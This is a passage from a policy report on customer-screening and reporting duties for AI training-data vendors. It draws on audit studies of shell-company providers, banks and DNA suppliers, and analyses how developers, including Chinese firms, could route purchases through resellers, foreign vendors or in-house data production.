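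Rules in allied countries would also reduce the legal conflicts. If German law required a German vendor to report to a German authority, the vendor would have a ground under the GDPR for collecting shareholders' names. The authority could then tell the US government about suspicious orders without sending it every customer's details.

Countries that supply the labour have less reason to join. The trade brings them jobs, and an Indian or Philippine recruiter that had to disclose its clients might lose work to one in a country without the rule. Their governments may be more interested in protecting workers. A law giving contractors the right to know which company they were ultimately working for would help those who had not been paid and let more of them recognise a barred buyer.

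## Field experiments: how well sellers check their customers

A law that covers data vendors still depends on their staff to ask who the customer is and act on the answer. No one appears to have tested whether data vendors do this, but researchers have posed as customers of company-formation firms, banks and DNA manufacturers. Banks have also filed reports on their customers for half a century, and government auditors have examined how investigators use those reports.

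### Firms that set up companies

A shell company has no real business. Most are lawful, and setting one up costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A buyer who wanted to hide behind one would usually get it from a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says that authorities must be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, they can do so only if the provider asked the customer for proof of identity.

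Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games* (2012), tested whether providers did ask. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to set up a company, valued confidentiality and asked which documents they would need. They randomly chose which version of the email a provider received. In the neutral version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In some other versions, he came from a very corrupt country and worked on government procurement. In others, he worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treated as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Some versions cited the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

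In 48 percent of the replies, the provider was willing to set up the company without proper identification (a certified copy of a government photo ID). This includes the 22 percent of replies in which the provider asked for no identification. The table excludes the separate American sample and shows results as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Asked for certified ID | Asked for no ID |
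|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Cited the FATF rule | 48.6% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Cited the rule and penalties | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Signs of corruption | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Telling providers about the rule made almost no difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Signs of corruption didn't make them stricter either. Among providers that replied, 34 percent asked the neutral consultant for certified ID and 33 percent asked the corrupt-looking one. Findley and colleagues stress that, among all providers contacted, fewer asked the corrupt-looking consultant for certified ID, but most of that drop is because fewer replied at all.

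Some providers probably meant their silence as a refusal, since the share that didn't reply rose from 45 to 58 percent when the email hinted at terrorism. But most of the silent providers were not refusing. The researchers later sent a harmless enquiry to those that had never replied, and over 90 percent ignored that too.

In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the share of firms offering to set up a company without ID from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Firms seem to have worried more about a familiar enforcer than a distant one. But they mostly reacted by not answering, and hardly any started asking for documents. Only ten of the 1,722 American firms ever asked for certified ID.

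Providers in tax havens checked their customers much better than their reputation suggests. A customer would have had to approach about 25 of them to find one that asked for no ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a later peer-reviewed analysis, also found that tax-haven firms responded to mentions of international law, unlike firms in general. Several countries that regulated providers had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not license them. The poor American results therefore show how sellers behave when a standard exists but nobody imposes it on them, which is roughly the position of data vendors today.

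Stricter laws do not guarantee better checks, however. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that drew an offer without ID rose from 8.7 percent in the first round to 10 percent, and the share that drew a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The list of providers had changed, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but the results show no clear improvement after a decade of new rules on company ownership.

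One of the main reforms in that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, but in many countries the register accepted whatever the owner declared. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". A data vendor that checked the sample buyer's answers against such a register might only find the same false statement there.

### The same test on banks

Unlike American company-formation firms, banks have a clear legal duty to check customers, and to check risky ones more closely. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies that appeared to carry different levels of risk and asked banks around the world for corporate accounts. The banks offered accounts to high-risk and low-risk companies about equally often, and identified their owners about equally well.

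The amount of money on offer made little difference either, which suggests that greed was not the explanation. Findley and colleagues think banks may simply follow routines. An employee who sends every enquirer the same list of required documents won't notice when an enquirer looks like a money launderer.

The results were mixed. The ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported in 2021 that the approaches went to 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, and that signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered emails. An email exchange captures only the start of a bank's checks, so some banks might have caught the problem before opening an account.

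A vendor negotiating a $12 million contract is less likely to treat the order as routine, because its staff will discuss the customer's needs for weeks. But those discussions will mostly be about spreadsheets and marking schemes. Unless someone has the job of asking who owns the buyer, the vendor could learn a great deal about the order without finding out.

### DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order resemble data vendors more closely than banks do, because part of the risk comes from the product itself. A paper in *Nature Communications* (2026) reports a test of whether DNA companies screened risky orders. According to DC Journal, 36 of 38 companies shipped the DNA, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry consortium with its own screening standards. Only one of the 36 asked for third-party evidence that the customer was authorised.

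Several companies replied that they had noticed the sensitive material and shipped it because the orders were legal. Some added that they couldn't voluntarily ask for proof of authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors. This explanation is self-serving but plausible. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that suppliers had no enforceable duty to follow the American screening guidance at the time, although other laws restricted some sequences.

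Data vendors are in much the same position. When Scale AI gave up its ByteDance deal, its competitors remained free to sell to Chinese developers. A duty on all vendors would keep careful ones from losing sales to less careful ones, at least among American companies. Some DNA suppliers want such a duty in their own industry. In The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one supplier calls for a national standard backed by audits and penalties.

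On November 5, 2026, the US government issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it does not cover suppliers that sell only to privately funded customers.

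A similar rule for training data could require AI developers with government contracts to buy only from vendors that check all their customers. This would put more pressure on vendors than McCaul's proposed condition on their own government contracts, because most of them earn far more from AI developers than from the army.

DNA suppliers also have experience asking what a purchase is for. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports that customers often write only "research purposes". Some suppliers worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their legitimacy. Under current guidance, suppliers should therefore ask every customer for basic identification and ask harder questions only when an order contains sequences of concern.

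For those orders, a supplier can ask the customer's biosafety officer, who oversees such work, to confirm that the institution has approved the project. This gives the supplier a second person to hold to account. However, many reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. AI developers have no established equivalent. A data vendor could ask a senior officer of the buyer's parent company to sign the end-use statement, but a company hiding its plans could presumably find someone willing to sign.

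### What banks' reports yield

American banks file two main kinds of report, and the proposals for data vendors include a counterpart to each. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, much as a vendor would report every sale above a threshold. Whether to file a suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the automatic reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (December 2024). It found that the number filed each year had risen by about 62 percent since 2002 and that investigators had opened only a small percentage of them, though they considered the reports useful. An unopened report may still have value because nobody knows in advance which customer will become a suspect, but the bank has to pay for every report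 it files.

The volume of reports is high partly because the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. According to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), the auditors also recommended dropping burdensome fields that investigators seldom use, simplifying the rules for adding up related transactions, and measuring how useful the reports are. A law on training data could set a date for reviewing its threshold, since prices in this trade may change much faster than inflation.

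Banks filed 2.4 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2020 and spent roughly 1 to 2 percent of their operating costs on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Money Laundering News. At 11 institutions that GAO studied, identity checks accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs and reporting for 28 percent (RegReport, *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds*, 2020). At the same rate, a data vendor with $100 million in operating costs would spend $1 million to $2 million a year on compliance, though it would probably spend less because it has so few customers to check.

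Fear of penalties gives banks a reason to report too much. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a transaction when

chance of a penalty for staying silent × size of the penalty > cost of reporting

If a report costs $200 to prepare and missing a criminal could bring a $1 million penalty, the bank should report even when the chance of that penalty is only 1 in 5,000. Raising the penalty to $10 million lowers the figure to 1 in 50,000, so the bank files still more reports about innocent customers. The government pays to read the reports, so the bank has no reason to consider that cost. It also has little reason to worry about how customers will react, because it must keep the reports secret from them.

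Banks have some grounds for this fear. Each year from 2015 to 2018, regulators cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised for violations, though few of these involved serious weaknesses. Banks also get little guidance on which reports are useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes a GAO finding that even the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, receives only limited data on how investigators use them. Without better data, neither the banks nor FinCEN can tell how many of the 2.4 million reports were unnecessary.

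In April 2026, FinCEN proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). Treasury officials said the existing system too often judged banks by the volume of their policies, procedures and reports (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). Under the proposal, supervisors would focus on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical faults (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Three other financial regulators proposed matching rules, and FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after it became final (Paul, Weiss, *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, 2026).

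The change might make banks less afraid of small mistakes. But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not change either kind of report or require investigators to say more about how they use the reports. A bank would still have good reason to file a doubtful report to protect itself against a large penalty.

### Few customers and large contracts

Training-data vendors should find checks easier than any of these businesses, because they have fewer customers, larger contracts and longer relationships. The number of reports would also be manageable. If 20 vendors each had 50 customers above the lower limit and filed a notice on each one every quarter, the authority would receive

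20 × 50 × 4 = 4,000 notices a year

A small office could read every notice from vendors, which is impossible with millions of bank reports. It could also tell vendors which notices were useful.

The difficulty is that a vendor has far more to lose by refusing a customer. If it keeps a third of the price after paying experts, as Mercor does, the sample order is worth $4 million to it before other costs. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would exceed that gain only if the fine were more than

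$4 million ÷ 0.10 = $40 million

A $10,000 fine would be enough to deter a company-formation firm that earns $1,000 from a customer. A training-data vendor would also lose any later orders, which could be worth more than the first.

A vendor's incentives also depend on who its main customers are. Mercor gets most of its revenue from a few model developers, and it would be reluctant to tell the government that one of them seemed to be hiding what it was building. It could also be more willing to turn away a small, suspicious buyer if those developers objected to the sale. A vendor that relied on Chinese developers would have the opposite incentive.

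Routine notices would suit large customers better than suspicion reports, because a vendor that must report every big sale isn't accusing anyone by reporting one. A vendor could also tell an offended customer that competing vendors have to ask the same questions, which the DNA suppliers could not say.

The authority could also test the vendors. Under the new DNA policy, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. An official could pose as a newly registered company that has no staff and is owned by a holding company, and ask a data vendor for a few hundred tasks. The official would have to keep up the pretence through several calls about what the tasks should cover, and there are too few vendors for an experiment on the scale of the shell-company study. But the authority could test every large vendor, and could see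 from each draft contract whether the vendor had asked who owned the holding company.

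## Case reports: intermediaries, foreign vendors and in-house supply

A developer could avoid even a careful vendor's checks by buying through another company, using a vendor in a country without know-your-customer and reporting duties, or making the environments and tasks itself. No data vendor has these duties yet, so there are no cases of developers avoiding them. But Chinese developers have found ways around limits on chips and on American AI models, and the Chinese press has described China's own data vendors in some detail.

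### Intermediaries

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Chinese company that had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model. The company first signed for the servers through a Singapore subsidiary and later used a newly registered Malaysian firm with local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The buyer in the sample order has much the same structure. Renting the chips was probably legal, since the Commerce Department did not restrict such remote access until November 2026. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses that rule.

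Chinese customers also reach American AI models through other companies. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers that illegally sells them access. Others have signed up under false identities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese start-ups of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using its technology to train their own models, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*.

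The 24,000 accounts are good evidence of how much effort some developers will make, but weaker evidence that they could fool a data vendor. Opening an account takes minutes and an employee may never look at it, whereas an impostor buying data would have to get through weeks of talks with the vendor and then pay millions of dollars. PYMNTS reports that Google advises companies selling access to models to watch for patterns of copying. Most data vendors can't monitor customers this way after delivering the data.

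Google also said it had disrupted similar copying in 2025 by researchers and private companies from around the world. A check for Chinese owners alone would have missed some of them.

Intermediaries are common in the data trade even when nobody is hiding their identity. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on Chinese data vendors, follows one order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. A Beijing developer budgeted 5 million yuan for it, or 50 yuan an item. The main contractor passed the work to regional firms at 30 yuan, and they passed it to campus agents at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. If a chain like this bought from an American vendor, the vendor would know only the company it dealt with directly. But a vendor that treated every middleman as a warning sign would raise a lot of false alarms.

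Some buyers like the distance that outside vendors provide. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that these vendors act as go-betweens for work on the edge of copyright and privacy law. Other vendors use many accounts to collect long worked answers from leading foreign models, then clean them and sell them as premium reasoning data. A developer that buys this data gets an American model's answers without opening an account, and no American data vendor makes a sale.

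Harvested answers like these seem to have been a good substitute for environments and experts when a developer was far behind, but a poorer one once it had nearly caught up. Z Finance estimates that imitating stronger models quickly brought Chinese teams to 80 or 90 percent of the leading models' performance. The teams then found that they could not overtake a model by copying it, and American companies tightened their controls on access, which the article gives as part of the reason for this year's rush to buy data. The percentages are loose, but an investor quoted in *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (韦, 2026) similarly said that copying had for a time greatly reduced Chinese developers' need for expert data.

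### UniPat, Humanlaya and other Chinese vendors

Just over twenty companies in China make training data, by 韦's count. The best known is UniPat, which former employees of Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent founded in late 2025. By September 2026 it was negotiating to raise $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the main investor, according to 虎嗅's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026).

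UniPat's published tests resemble the products of American vendors. One gives a model 106 tasks across 23 business programs. 虎嗅网 reports that another has 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, each with about 22 marking criteria. American developers have begun to cite UniPat's tests when describing their own models.

Humanlaya, a competitor, buys the internal records of bankrupt companies. It looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak, because their emails and work tickets show how a real office ran. Vendors can rebuild those systems as a simulated company. In November it announced that it would spend 100 million yuan (about $15 million) recruiting working specialists in finance, medicine, industry and law, according to 钛媒体's *Humanlaya发布亿元专家招募计划，覆盖金融、医疗等领域*. Mercor, which pays two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, paid them roughly that much every week in the first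 half of 2026.

The valuations reflect investors' hopes more than what the companies deliver. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that the vendor had only $30 million in orders. Orders may not become revenue, either. 韦 explains that the customer's researchers inspect each batch, and if several in a row fall short, the customer can cut or cancel the rest.

Z Finance puts China's total budget for high-end training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). UniPat's valuation would be at least eight times that. The budget also conflicts with 虎嗅's report that a few of the new vendors have already passed $100 million in revenue, since three such companies would account for all of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that six Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American vendors, unless much of that money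 pays for simpler labelling, which EconoTimes notes the estimate includes. These figures are too uncertain to calculate the Chinese vendors' market share.

Developers usually inspect only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so some contractors do the first 5 percent carefully and fill the rest by script. According to 虎嗅网, many newer vendors still sell recordings of a person carrying out a task, with every step fixed in advance. These recordings can show a model what the person did, but they are of little use for reinforcement learning because the environment may not respond if the model tries another route.

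Buyers have started to test each vendor by training a model with and without its data, and they drop vendors whose data adds nothing. This should improve quality fairly quickly. Most of the stories about bad data come from unnamed people in the industry. Z Finance also takes several details from the reporters who wrote 虎嗅网's article, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

Chinese developers keep buying from the United States, which is the best sign that Chinese substitutes are still inferior. 虎嗅, citing Forbes, links AfterQuery to Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, and Turing to ByteDance. The Chinese buyers have vendors nearby and know that American politicians want to stop the sales, so they presumably get something they can't easily find at home. Dagher cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026 and found "almost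 no data industry" comparable to the American one. His observation is becoming dated, though, since one of 韦's investors noticed the wave of new Chinese teams only in May and June.

Continued purchases may have other explanations. The purchasing manager who spoke to Z Finance said that large companies had approved big budgets for both chips and data at the start of the year. The best chips were hard to get, so the companies saw no harm in buying extra data. A vendor also can't sell a customer the same material twice, so a developer that wants new material every month may need American and Chinese vendors at once.

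For expert work, the most likely explanation is still that the substitutes are inferior. But according to 虎嗅网, China's data trade is only six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's, and Congress could easily take longer than that to pass a law. Chinese vendors could catch up first in work on Chinese material, such as the Chinese-language finance tasks that the start-up Copula Lab is developing. An American company that wanted to train agents in secret could order office tasks from these Chinese vendors, and no American vendor would have anything to report.

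### What developers make themselves

If Alibaba and Tencent invest in UniPat, they will partly own one of their suppliers, an arrangement close to making the data in-house. Other Chinese developers do much of the work with their own staff. People familiar with DeepSeek told 虎嗅网 that nine-tenths of its researchers work on data, and that research groups waiting for chips spend the time labelling. That share doesn't show how much of its data DeepSeek makes itself, because data work includes choosing and checking purchased data, and the company employs someone specifically to buy it.

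A vendor in the same article said that Moonshot seldom buys from outside, while Tencent and Alibaba, like ByteDance, increased their purchases in 2026. The claim about Moonshot seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis, which believes Surge's environments contributed a lot to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Both could be true if Moonshot bought rarely and chose well, but no published contract supports either claim.

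Developers can also have a model build the environments. DeepSeek described one such system in its December 2025 technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. An AI agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, and gathers information into a small database. It writes tools for using the database, then a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the answer. It then makes the task harder in steps, adding tools as needed. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 1,827 environments, more than three times as many as in the sample order, and 4,417 tasks, a little under half as many. Training on them raised the model's scores on outside tests of tool use.

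The method works best when a task is hard to do but easy to check. A program can confirm that a trip stays within its budget, but it can't easily check whether a lawyer made the right concessions in a lease. Tasks like the lease still need marking criteria from experts, sometimes 40 or 50 per task and occasionally more than 100. DeepSeek's decision to employ a data buyer suggests that its own system does not meet all its needs.

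Vendors are automating too. An investor told 韦 that some start-ups have automated close to half of certain steps in making data, and in some cases 70 to 80 percent, though start-ups may have reason to exaggerate these figures to investors. 韦 adds that few of them could automate the whole cycle in which a system writes tasks, attempts them, judges the results and improves the model. That takes a leading model, a lot of computing power and first-rate researchers, which limits serious attempts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of unusually rich newcomers.

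The published spending figures don't separate purchases from in-house work. According to 韦, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on data in 2025 and expected to spend $8 billion in 2030, and Anthropic's managers discussed spending $1 billion on environments within a year. These sums suggest that the companies don't expect models to make data almost free. But part of the $8 billion could pay for OpenAI's own staff and computing, which no vendor would report.

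Salaries give a rough idea of when in-house work is worth it. An industry insider told Z Finance that a top employee on 100,000 yuan a month is much more useful for data work than one on 30,000. A year of the expensive employee costs 1.2 million yuan. At the 1,000 to 3,000 yuan that vendors charge for a record of someone's work, the same money buys

1,200,000 ÷ 3,000 = 400 records, or 1,200,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,200 records

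so the employee would have to produce roughly two to five usable records every working day to be cheaper, before any spending on computing. Someone who builds an automatic system could manage that easily. Someone who writes tasks by hand probably couldn't.

Besides money, career incentives are an obstacle. The insider said that ByteDance's video team makes excellent data because its senior people do the work themselves, but that nobody wanted to lead the same effort for language models. At many large companies, promotions go to researchers who publish papers or design new models, and few of them want to spend a year cleaning data.

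The richest developers could therefore realistically avoid a vendor duty by producing their own data in any subject, and many more could do so in subjects where a program can check the answer. A small company working in secret could download a strong model and have it generate coding tasks. But it would struggle to produce 3,000 good tasks in corporate law without hiring lawyers, whom it would probably find through a vendor.

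A reported purchase may also yield more training data than the report shows. 虎嗅网 reports that developers sometimes rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000. An official who took the sample order's 10,000 tasks as the size of the training set could therefore underestimate it by a factor of three.

### How much an authority would see

Suppose that 30 percent of all purchases go to vendors with a reporting duty, and that a fifth of those pass through resellers whose real customer the vendor doesn't identify. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either share. The authority would see the true buyer in

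0.30 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.24

or 24 percent of purchases. That sounds poor, but most developers buy repeatedly. If a developer places five equal orders, and each has an independent 24 percent chance of being visible, the chance that the authority sees at least one is

1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.75

An authority that sees one order learns that the buyer exists but little about the scale of its plans. Suppose the developer divided the $12 million sample order into five orders of $2.4 million, and the law required a full report only when a customer's known spending reached $5 million. The authority would have to see three of the orders to require the report. With the same independent chances of seeing each order, the probability is about 9 percent.

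The 75 percent figure also holds only if developers choose their suppliers at random. Suppose 100 developers place five orders each and the authority sees 24 percent of the orders, or 120. If those 120 are spread randomly, the authority sees at least one order from about 75 developers. But if 24 developers always buy openly and the other 76 never do, all 120 orders come from the same 24 developers. The authority then misses every developer that set out to hide, however many orders they placed.

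Extending the duty to more vendors raises the average chance of detection but may not help with these developers. If the reporting vendors had 75 percent of the market, 60 percent of purchases would be visible, and the chance of seeing at least one of five independent orders would be 99 percent. For a developer that could get everything it needed from UniPat or its own staff, the chance of detection would still be close to zero.

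The odds improve when the other routes can't supply everything. Say the developer can fill three of its orders in-house, but the other two require specialists whom only the reporting vendors can provide. It sends both through resellers, and a vendor that checks owners properly has an even chance of discovering who is behind each one. The authority then learns of the developer with a probability of

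1 − 0.5² = 0.75

If both orders go through the same reseller, the figure could be as low as 50 percent, because a vendor that accepted the story once might accept it again. In this example, the quality of the substitutes and of the vendors' checks matters more than the share of the market the law covers.

### What evasion costs

Each of these routes burdens the buyer in some way, and supporters of a duty can reasonably count that as a benefit. Dagher argues that even where China could reproduce American data, doing so would use up scarce computing power and labour. Bad substitutes can also do damage. Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher whom Dagher quotes, said that researchers don't want broken environments because they make models worse.

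For the sample order, a reseller might add 10 percent, or $1.2 million. If a foreign vendor's tasks were cheaper but a fifth of them failed inspection, the buyer would have to order 12,500 to get 10,000 good ones. Delay may hurt the buyer more than the reseller's markup or the failed tasks. Leading developers now release models about once a month, according to 韦, so a buyer that spends three months finding a discreet supplier could fall three releases behind.

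A House bill from April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have officials identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, PYMNTS reports. Lawmakers could threaten the same sanctions against training-data buyers who give a false name. Resellers may be easier to deter than developers, because a reseller earns only a commission but could lose its whole business.

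These costs would affect buyers very differently. An honest company saves almost nothing by avoiding a short report, so even a small extra cost should keep it with the reporting vendors. A barred buyer can't buy openly at any price, so it will pay a large premium, and the duty works more like a tax than a ban. An American start-up that wants to keep its agents secret falls between the two, and its choice would depend heavily on how much it trusts the government to keep reports confidential.

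Nobody has good figures for these costs, though most of them are measurable. Investigators who uncover a resale could compare the reseller's price and delivery time with the vendor's own. Developers' tests of individual vendors would show the difference in quality, but developers keep the results private. A university or government laboratory could run a public test by buying 1,000 tasks from an American vendor and 1,000 comparable tasks from a Chinese one, then training a separate copy of the same open model on each set. At $200 to $2,000 a task, the data would cost $400,000 to $4 million. Mercor's run on 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of computing power, so two runs on 1,000 tasks each might add $550,000.

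To measure how many buyers a duty drives away, officials would also need each vendor's sales by customer and country for a year or two before the duty begins. Without those figures, a fall in reported sales to Singapore could mean that barred buyers had given up, moved to UniPat, or found a better reseller.
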